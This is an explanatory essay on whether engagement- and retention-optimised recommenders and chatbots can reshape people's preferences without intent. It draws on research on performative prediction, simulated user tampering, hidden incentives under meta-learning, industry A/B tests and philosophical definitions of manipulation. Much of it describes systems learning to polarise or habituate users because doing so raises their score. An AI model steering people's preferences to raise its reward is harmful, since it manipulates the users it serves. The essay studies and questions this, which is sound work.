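# How AI systems told to maximise engagement, retention, efficiency or stability can manipulate society without political intent

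## What is an optimisation objective, and what is said to follow from it?

An optimisation objective is the quantity that engineers train or instruct a system to maximise or minimise. In a video app, it might be viewing time. The app records how long each person watches each clip, which clips they skip and when they next open the app. A model uses those records to predict how long a person would watch each clip the app could show next. The app shows the clip with the highest prediction, records what the person does, and adjusts the model to make its predictions more accurate. It repeats this process for every user. The process doesn't require anyone to tell the model what a clip is about or decide what viewers should believe.

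Several writers have argued that a system of this kind can still change the society around it, because some ways of raising the number work by changing the people whose behaviour it measures. Viewers might come to want different things, and the people who make clips might make different ones. The same argument covers chatbots that companies tune to bring users back, software that managers use to speed up work, and public services that officials run for efficiency or order. Whether the argument is right is largely an empirical question, but the terms need defining first, because at least three different mechanisms share the same name.

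### What the system counts

The ranker is the model that scores the clips and puts them in order. Engagement is the activity the app can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time, such as a week. Designers usually use both as proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for what somebody really wants, which may differ between the company and the viewer. A company that sells advertising by the minute may want viewing time almost for its own sake, while the viewer wants something harder to measure, such as an evening well spent.

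Companies change their proxies. Netflix once ran a prize for predicting customers' DVD ratings, which record what people say they like. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), the company found behaviour more useful for its business objectives, and began optimising its recommendations for engagement and eventually for retention.

Retention is hard to optimise because the reward arrives late. A click follows within seconds of showing an item, but any of the fifty items a person saw today could have contributed to a return visit next Tuesday. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward over time, suits this problem. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, set out a full design for a feed trained this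 way. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested the design on synthetic data and on data from online shopping, where the items are products, but the same logic applies to the video app's clips.

After each item the system receives a reward, which is a weighted sum of the things the designers chose to count. Zou and colleagues give three examples: clicks, how far the person scrolls, and how soon they return. They score the return as a constant divided by the time between two visits, so a shopper who comes back after an hour earns the system 24 times as much on that measure as one who comes back after a day. The system then estimates the value of showing an item by adding up the rewards it expects from now on:

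value = expected (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward from the present item, r₁ the reward from the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the reward from the present item counts.

An invented example shows how changing γ alone can change which clip the ranker shows. Suppose a viewer shown clip A watches it for three minutes, then watches one minute of every later clip. If shown clip B instead, she watches it for only two minutes, but then watches two minutes of every later clip. With γ = 0, clip A is worth 3 and clip B is worth 2, so the ranker shows A. With γ = 0.9 and a feed that never ends, the later clips have a combined weight of 9. Clip A is then worth 3 + 9 = 12 and clip B is worth 2 + 18 = 20, so the ranker shows B.

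The sum does not record why she watches more after clip B. She may have found a series she loves, or clip B may have altered her tastes or started a habit she would rather not have. Zou and colleagues reason that people use a system more often when its items satisfy them, so they treat a short gap between visits as a sign of satisfaction. That is a reasonable guess for a shop, but a compulsive visitor would produce the same short gap as a contented one. Even simple signals are ambiguous in this way. They acknowledge, for example, that skipping could come from casual browsing, indifference or annoyance.

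### Two laws about targets

Economists and social scientists noticed the weakness of proxies well before social media feeds existed. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) worded it in an article on European monetary policy, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The book chapter *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) gives the printed source as his paper "The Problems of Monetary Management: The UK Experience".

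Goodhart's law began with monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and each tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post that is evidently Goodhart's own account. He describes the law there as a throwaway line based on limited observation, though people sometimes cite it as if it were a theorem. He credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the version most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

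*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, because people buy rings before they marry and many have children afterwards. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation would no longer hold, because it depended on nobody trying to use it to control births.

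Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, dates from the same decade and goes further than Goodhart's. It holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, in the United States, schools paid contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, with the pay based on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring learning, which is Goodhart's point, but the teaching also got worse. Campbell's law is the closer precedent for the claim about AI because it covers this damage to the institution. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

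Neither law implies that every proxy fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe cases in which optimising a metric improves a system until further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) make a stronger claim. In their model, maximising a proxy utility eventually lowers the true utility, given a condition they consider plausible. The philosophical paper *Against Proxy* critically examines that model and notes that proxies are also useful because they let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. An assessment of a particular feed or chatbot should therefore examine how hard the system optimises its proxy and what gets worse as a result.

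### Selection, adaptation and steering

The claim that optimisation reshapes society bundles together three routes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Selection means that the system shows more of whatever raises the number it is told to maximise. If clips of people quarrelling hold viewers ten per cent longer than clips of people explaining things, a ranker that maximises viewing time will rank the quarrels higher. The public then sees itself quarrelling more often, even though no viewer has changed yet and no clip-maker has done anything new. Even a ranker that looks only one clip ahead will do this.

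Adaptation happens outside the machine, when people and organisations whose income or standing depends on the number change what they produce. For example, the clip-maker who used to explain things notices that quarrels reach more viewers, and picks a quarrel. This is an instance of Campbell's law, and people do all the strategising. A printed league table could have the same effect, as the Texarkana contractors showed, so if AI makes any difference here, it would have to be through how quickly the system responds and how many people depend on it.

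The route that alarms people most is steering, in which the system scores higher because its users have changed, so training favours whatever changes them. Steering occurs only if some of what the system shows changes people in a lasting way, the changed people produce more of what the objective counts, and training picks up the connection. Any of these conditions could fail. A side effect of selection can also be mistaken for steering. For example, a viewer who is shown many quarrels may grow angrier without watching any longer. That would affect society, perhaps seriously, but it would not be steering, because the anger would not have raised the system's score.

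None of the three requires consciousness or a political aim. A ranker need not contain a statement of its objective, because the training process supplies the reward and keeps the adjustments that increase it. If political quarrels hold attention, the ranker promotes them for the same reason it promotes anything else that does. Political effects can therefore occur without a political motive in the company or its software, so they do not show that anybody wanted them.

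### How the claim took shape

By 1960, machines could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, discussed them that year in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He concluded that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it" (Wiener, 1960). He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that fills up with bottles nobody will buy and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game whose rules do not match the country's real interests, and so wins on points at the cost of national survival.

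The checkers programs were real, but the factory and the war machine were thought experiments, and neither shows a machine steering people. The surplus bottles ruin the factory's owner but don't change the customers' tastes. Wiener contributed the idea that an instruction can differ from the purpose behind it, and that people may notice the difference too late.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the system presents. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the central passage. Russell argues that the solution for such an algorithm is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to find items the user likes, because a predictable user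 is easier to supply with items they will click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he writes, so the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to increase its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union among the consequences.

Russell wrote this in the present tense, but much of it was conjecture, including the claims that extreme users are easier to predict, that algorithms of the day had learned this, and that the effect was large enough to move politics. According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but existing ones probably did not. The post argues that changing what people want is hard, so any gain from it would be too small to detect amid random noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing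 people's preferences from giving them new information. If a feed introduces someone to a new channel, they will click on more of the follow-up videos, but they may have wanted such videos all along.

Another difficulty with Russell's argument, as he states it, is that a system that maximises only the probability of the next click does not score any higher when a user becomes more predictable next month. The argument works only if the system optimises over a longer period, or if later clicks feed back into its training in some other way. One reply to the forum post noted that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, though the commenter could not tell whether a method with no planning would have worked as well.

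Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published the broadest version of the argument in his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argues that goals are already easier to pursue when they are easy to measure. He expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through vast numbers of strategies for ones that improve the measured result. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because success can't be measured quickly. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

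The essay then forecasts that people will, for a while, recognise the failures, improve their proxies and forbid the worst abuses. As systems grow more complex, this repair work will itself be done by trial and error against some other easy measure. Eventually companies will make their profits mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces will keep reported security high by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, since many really will be getting richer. The second half of the essay covers a separate worry about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and the argument about measurement does not depend on it.

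Christiano supports the forecast with reasoning and examples but no data. He says none of the concerns are new, and he concedes that, at least early on, the process would look much like corporate lobbying and the ordinary failures of human institutions. He also expects legitimate arguments about whether the purposes AI systems end up serving are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

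## Why would optimising a target change people instead of serving them?

Russell and Christiano both assume that a system can sometimes score higher by changing people than by giving them what they already want. Whether a particular system can do this depends on how people respond to what it shows them and on how its designers train it. Researchers have studied both factors using mathematical models and simulations. The simplest model involves only a forecast that influences its own outcome.

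### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Machine learning usually assumes that a model has no effect on the data it learns from. A bank's credit model breaks this assumption. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative, and gives recommendations that shape preferences as another example.

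The data that people produce depends on the model in use, so we can write its distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. Engineers usually cope with shifting data by retraining. They collect the data that people produced under the current model, fit a new model to it, deploy that one and start again. A model is performatively stable if retraining gives back the same model, which means it is the best model for the data that people produce while it is in use.

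Suppose a video app forecasts how many minutes a day a viewer will spend watching clips of quarrels, and shows her more of them when the forecast is higher. She watches for 10 + 0.5θ minutes, where θ is the forecast. With no forecast she watches for 10 minutes, so the first forecast is 10. The app acts on that forecast, she watches for 15 minutes, and the engineers retrain the model to forecast 15. The next forecasts are 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. From then on the forecast is correct, but she watches for 10 of those 20 minutes only because the app acts on it.

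The viewer may watch more quarrels only because the app shows her more of them, which would be selection and need not involve any change in her tastes. D(θ) covers any way the data can change, including when people adapt to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who respond to the bank's model by changing things like their number of open credit lines.

Forecasts settle only if the feedback is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues define ε as the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, and they prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is small relative to the curvature of the error measure. For squared error, ε has to be below 1. In the example it is 0.5, so each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. If the viewer watched for 10 + θ minutes instead, the forecasts would run 10, 20, 30 and never settle. Forecasts can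 also cycle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a broad class of methods that learn continuously from incoming data also converges to stable models. Recommender systems are a natural case. But a stable model can still be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining settles on the worst available model when each is judged on the data it produces.

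Retraining also differs from steering, as a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. The coin's odds move towards whatever the model forecasts. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the model forecasts an even chance, and retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, which is then correct. A forecast of 83 per cent would be too high, since the coin would land heads only 77 per cent of the time, but its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin would be less random. Retraining misses this forecast because each round takes the latest data as given. To find it, somebody has to compare models by the results that each one produces after deployment.

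### When a changed reader is worth more

In this framework, the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. This leaves out people's memories, since what they saw yesterday can change what they click today.

Suppose a reader clicks on a news item with probability 0.6 and on a sensational item with probability 0.4. After seeing two sensational items, she acquires a taste for them and clicks on later ones with probability 0.9. Ten news items produce 10 × 0.6 = 6 expected clicks, while ten sensational items produce 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.9 = 8. A learner that maximises only the next click shows her news, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, but one that maximises clicks over all ten items shows her sensational items.

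Sensation overtakes news within only four items, with 2.6 total expected clicks against 2.4. In an endless feed with the discount factor γ from Zou and colleagues' formula, sensation wins once γ exceeds about 0.63. The one-step learner can reach the same result by accident. If it shows two sensational items at random, as learning systems often do to gather data, the next sensational item will have 0.9 expected clicks against 0.6 for news, and the learner will show sensation from then on. The reader changes in the same way, although the training never rewarded the first two items for changing her.

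Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to check for such an incentive before anyone trains a system. The designer draws a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their recommender example, the posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect them by a second route:

posts shown → reader's later opinions → clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its influence on that variable affects the score it can expect when it acts optimally. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the score. The reader's later opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not, because no post can change them after the fact. Anger that has no effect on her clicks does not lie on such a path either, so the system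 has no incentive to cause it.

The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the invented reader's taste for sensation rose only to 0.5, the arrows would be the same, but ten sensational items would earn 4.8 clicks, and news would earn more at every horizon. The argument for steering therefore depends on facts about people that nobody can learn from the software's design.

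### Simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the same kind of diagram to media feeds and then simulate a feed. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. User tampering changes the user's preferences while the click count stays accurate.

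Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that offers each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The learning algorithm trains on five users, who range from strongly left to strongly right. The strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. When a user on one side sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises, to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they say they greatly simplified it. The algorithm had no access to the rule and received only the number of articles recommended from each source and the number clicked.

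With left-wing users, the trained system went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which way the user leaned. In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles to users who had moved further left. With right-wing users, the pattern was reversed. The centrist user got centrist articles, because recommendations could not polarise that user under the simulation's rules. The same three phases appeared when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the system on polarisable users who were not in its training.

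Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate. It performed about as well as the tampering policy. They find this worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the tampering policy even though a comparable one existed. The result could also be a sign that tampering gained little, although the comparison is not clean, since the random phase would have polarised some users too. Their learning method provably converges on the best policy, so even a very small advantage was enough for it to learn tampering. Industrial systems have no such guarantee, and a small advantage might never affect what they learn.

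*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a one-step recommender with a long-horizon one on the same simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all the users started with similar preferences. Users in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose what to want. The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting point and gathered them in one region. The one-step recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind.

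To judge whether such a shift was bad, Carroll and colleagues proposed comparing it with "safe shifts", meaning changes that a designer has some reason to trust. They used two crude versions, one in which preferences stay as they were at the start and one in which they develop as they would under a random feed. They then scored the items users actually chose by each set of preferences. They also trained a recommender whose objective added those two scores to ordinary engagement, which penalised it for moving users away from the safe shifts.

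| Preferences used for scoring | One-step | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best on engagement, the only one of the three measures that an ordinary engagement objective includes, and worst on the other two. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree, particularly as it left engagement lower than with the one-step recommender.

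These scores relied on knowing how the simulated users' preferences really worked, which no company knows about its customers. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a user model trained only on past feeds and choices. The penalty still helped, raising the sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. They say they chose a setup in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will have that property.

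### Whose preferences should count?

If a feed is scored by the preferences people started with, every change of mind counts as a loss, even though people sometimes come to want better things, occasionally because of something a feed showed them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when its own actions can change them.

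The choice of which preferences to judge by can decide which policy counts as best, even for the invented news reader. Suppose her chance of clicking on an item measures how much she values it. Ten sensational items are worth 4 by her earlier preferences, 9 by her later ones, and 8 if each item counts at the value she gave it at the time. Ten news items are worth 6 by all three standards, so news is better by her earlier preferences and worse by the other two standards.

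Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly score each outcome by the user's preferences at the time, because each click reflects those preferences. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him, even though at the start he wants never to see such material.

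Using Bob's earlier preferences would protect him here, but it can fail just as badly. If he already believes in the conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

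Mathematics is not enough to make the choice. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with exercise, which someone may dislike at first and value later, the numbers could be identical and most people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of serving a person whose preferences change, and extend the analysis to language models trained on human feedback. Every definition either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that, in many settings, the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

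A higher score on a feed's objective can't show whether a change in its users was good for them. To judge that, somebody has to supply and defend a standard from outside the objective.

### Can a short horizon keep the incentive out of reach?

An obvious precaution is to set γ to 0, so that the system gets no reward for the later effects of what it shows. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how well this works. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but also by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because their interests have changed or because the unpredictable ones have left.

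Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the training method doesn't pick it up. They built very simple tasks to check for this. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round, while cooperating makes the next round worth one point more. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −½. But with γ = 0, the next round doesn't count, so the learner should defect, and under ordinary training it nearly always did.

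They then added meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters the learners' training settings. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often cooperated. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when the outer process compared them, so it copied them. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where making a bad forecast makes a later quantity easier to predict.

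One learner cooperated without any meta-learning. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again with γ = 0, and it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous move, its record consisted mostly of cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −½. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating in the current round. It had treated a correlation as an effect, and so behaved as if it had counted future rewards.

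The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit a learner creates goes to the one that replaces it. In both simple tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. With small populations and very short intervals, however, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy model of a news service. Showing an article to a type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and sped up changes in the make-up of the audience. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single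 type of user. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than about 60 per cent accurate. Among weaker ones, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Context swapping did not work well here. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that meta-learning can increase it.

### What deployed rankers optimise

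All the steering results above come from simulations in which the researchers wrote the rule for how users or their environment change. None shows that a deployed feed has learned to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues said in their 2022 paper that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured".

The main objection to applying these results to real feeds, which Russell's argument also faced, is that deployed rankers mostly predict the next click or the next few minutes of viewing, so they aren't rewarded for changing what people do later. They can still influence people without steering them, as the one-step recommender did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

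The objection is weaker for systems that look further ahead, and some of these are now in use. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform, which compared a ranker trained by reinforcement learning with one that maximised the immediate response. The ranker trained by reinforcement learning got 8.85 per cent more watches. The test resembles the choice between news and sensation in the worked example, but this ranker looks ahead only within a single session, which leaves little time for tastes to change and for that change to increase the reward. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, engineers used reinforcement learning to increase the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a particular video-maker. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that weekly retention on the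 short-video feed rose by 0.021 per cent in the test, but does not present retention as the reward.

Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, comes closer to training for return visits. Its engineers trained a model to predict whether a user would come back to a saved Pin on the same day or within seven days, and used the predictions in ranking. They tested it for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), clicks on saved Pins by returning users rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day. This training on return behaviour is fairly benign, since the users had chosen to save those Pins.

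A platform can also raise retention by changing which people use it. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (2026) describes a short-video platform that predicts retention when it bids for advertising space, to judge which potential users are worth paying to attract. If the bids favour people who are likely to stay, average retention rises without any change in the feed or in anybody's tastes. The platform would then be deliberately causing the kind of audience shift that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

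Defenders of the steering argument can also reply that, even if each ranker predicts only the next click, the company chooses between rankers by A/B testing. It gives each of two randomly chosen groups of users a different version and keeps the one that does better on measures such as retention, so it judges each version on the behaviour of people that version has already influenced. Retraining never makes this comparison, which could have found the exaggerated coin forecast. A/B testing also resembles the outer process in population-based training, although Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests. If users stay in the same group throughout, the test is the opposite of context swapping, because each version keeps the benefit of whatever it has done to its users.

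The strength of this reply depends on how long the tests run. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a new recommender on Kuaishou's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users. The company tested it for one week, judging it on time spent in the app and a seven-day retention measure. Two papers from 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* and *Uncertainty as Remedy*, also report seven-day tests. A week may be long enough for someone to pick up a habit of opening an app, but it is probably too short for a feed to change someone's political outlook and then benefit from the change. A slower effect would not simply show up in the next test, because both new groups would arrive with the same history, so the effect would give neither version an advantage.

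These A/B tests can, however, detect very small gains. OneRec's engineers treat a change of 0.01 per cent in seven-day retention as statistically significant. This weakens the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum that any gain from changing people would be too small to distinguish from noise, at least when the gain appears within days. But an A/B test compares only the versions that engineers have built, so it can select for changing users only if one of those versions already happens to change them in a way that improves the metric. Population-based training had many learners and many rounds in which such a version could emerge.

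Some of the gains probably come from serving people better. The 2026 questionnaire system learned from users' reports of their own satisfaction, and in its test both reported satisfaction and time spent in the app rose. Other effects are not part of the target. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) records increases of 9.6 to 29.2 per cent in likes, follows, comments and forwards, while "cold-start" views (views of videos with little or no track record) fell by 44.7 per cent on the main feed and 36.7 per cent on the lighter version of the app.

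After testing two rankers on separate groups of users, a company could put both groups on the same ranker to begin to tell whether the earlier rankers had served users' tastes or changed them. If the groups then chose different things from the same feed, the earlier rankers would have had a lasting effect on their choices, though some users might have discovered something they would always have liked.

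## Can a system manipulate people if it intends nothing?

Suppose a company ran that comparison and found that one of its rankers had left people more anxious. The ranker scores each clip by how much longer it predicts the viewer will keep scrolling. Clips about burglaries and disease symptoms worry people, and worried people scroll for longer in search of reassurance, so the ranker now puts those clips at the top. Nobody at the company planned this, and the ranker contains no measure of anxiety. Nadia, one of the users, used to put her phone down after twenty minutes, but now she scrolls for an hour and usually regrets it.

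The feed has clearly influenced Nadia. Whether it has also manipulated her depends on whether manipulation requires an intention, and philosophers disagree about that. The word matters because people normally use "manipulation" as an accusation.

### Definitions that require an intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in March 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each family includes definitions that mention intention. Jason Hanna, for example, writes of the intentional use of nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Robert Noggle's account also has an agent who intentionally influences someone's attitudes. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), Werner considers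 Noggle's account the most significant of its kind.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", a definition that has been especially influential in debates about online manipulation. By "hidden" they mean that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version, in which the influence must be intentional and covert and must target and exploit weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. Much of this fits Nadia, who has no idea why she sees so many burglaries. But the ranker intends nothing, so by this definition it influences her without manipulating her. Nobody at the company manipulates her either, because nobody there knew about the influence.

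The requirement of intent usefully excludes accidents. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober and has left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him any reason, but has not manipulated him.

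Some philosophers think manipulation requires only a weaker kind of intention. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it, and that she may not know she has this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but her presents are plausibly a manipulative attempt to do so. These arguments don't apply to a ranker, however, because unlike Joan, it has no grievance, conscious or not.

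The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm much like Nadia's feed, which tries variations of an interface and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour. One could say that manipulation never requires intention, or that the algorithm does not manipulate because it has no intentions. The article suggests that many readers will dislike both answers. As a compromise, Sven Nyholm calls such influence "manipulation-like". Other philosophers have tried to find something short of intention that an algorithm could have.

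### Indifference to a person's reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk begins *(Online) Manipulation* by arguing that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who had no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her plans. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride would stop being manipulation if she saw through it, even though he had done the same thing. He worries that policymakers who think manipulation must be hidden will find it easier to educate the public than to regulate the manipulators.

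Klenk's own definition has two conditions. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons she may have for doing so. On this definition, parents who use whatever trick works to get a small child to bed are manipulating the child, even though they may be right that the child needs sleep. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, so calling something manipulation does not, for him, imply that it is wrong. He originally called this kind of influence careless but has since switched to "indifference". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

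A ranker scored only on scrolling easily meets the condition about disregard, since nothing in its training depends on whether a clip shows Nadia a reason to keep watching. It is harder to see how the ranker could have an aim. Klenk still argues that newsfeed algorithms manipulate users, because they do not intend their means of influence to reveal users' reasons. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024), he appeals to function to account for the aim. YouTube's recommender has the function of maximising engagement, so its influence on viewers is not accidental. Saying that it "wants" them to stay is a metaphor for that function.

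If a function can stand in for an aim, the feed manipulates Nadia. The ranker picked her neighbour's cookery clips by the same measure, so his feed manipulates him too, although he is glad to have watched them. Every feed ranked purely for engagement would be manipulative, whatever it showed. Klenk can accept this because his definition is morally neutral, but it doesn't explain what went wrong for Nadia and not for her neighbour. His 2022 chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts instead from the person being manipulated and argues that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour, and that this injustice need not involve anyone's intentions. To apply this account to Nadia, one would have to show that the feed treats her unjustly.

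### How selection can imitate a purpose

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees. Male bees try to mate with them and carry away pollen. An orchid has no brain and nothing in it represents a bee, yet its flowers are well suited to deceiving bees. The resemblance evolved because it attracted males. In past generations, plants whose flowers happened to resemble female bees more closely drew more males and left more seed, and their descendants inherited the resemblance.

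Training keeps the adjustments that raise the ranker's score, so it can likewise fit a feed to a goal that nothing in the software represents. But people at the company chose to select for scrolling, so in that respect training is closer to dog breeding than to the evolution of orchids.

Breeding can also produce traits that nobody selected for. Breeders who chose dogs for their flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. Nadia's anxiety could be a similar by-product. Burglary clips may be surprising as well as worrying, and perhaps the surprise keeps people scrolling. A company could investigate this by comparing the rankings of clips that are equally surprising but not equally worrying. If the more worrying clips still ranked higher, that would suggest that worry contributed to their ranking.

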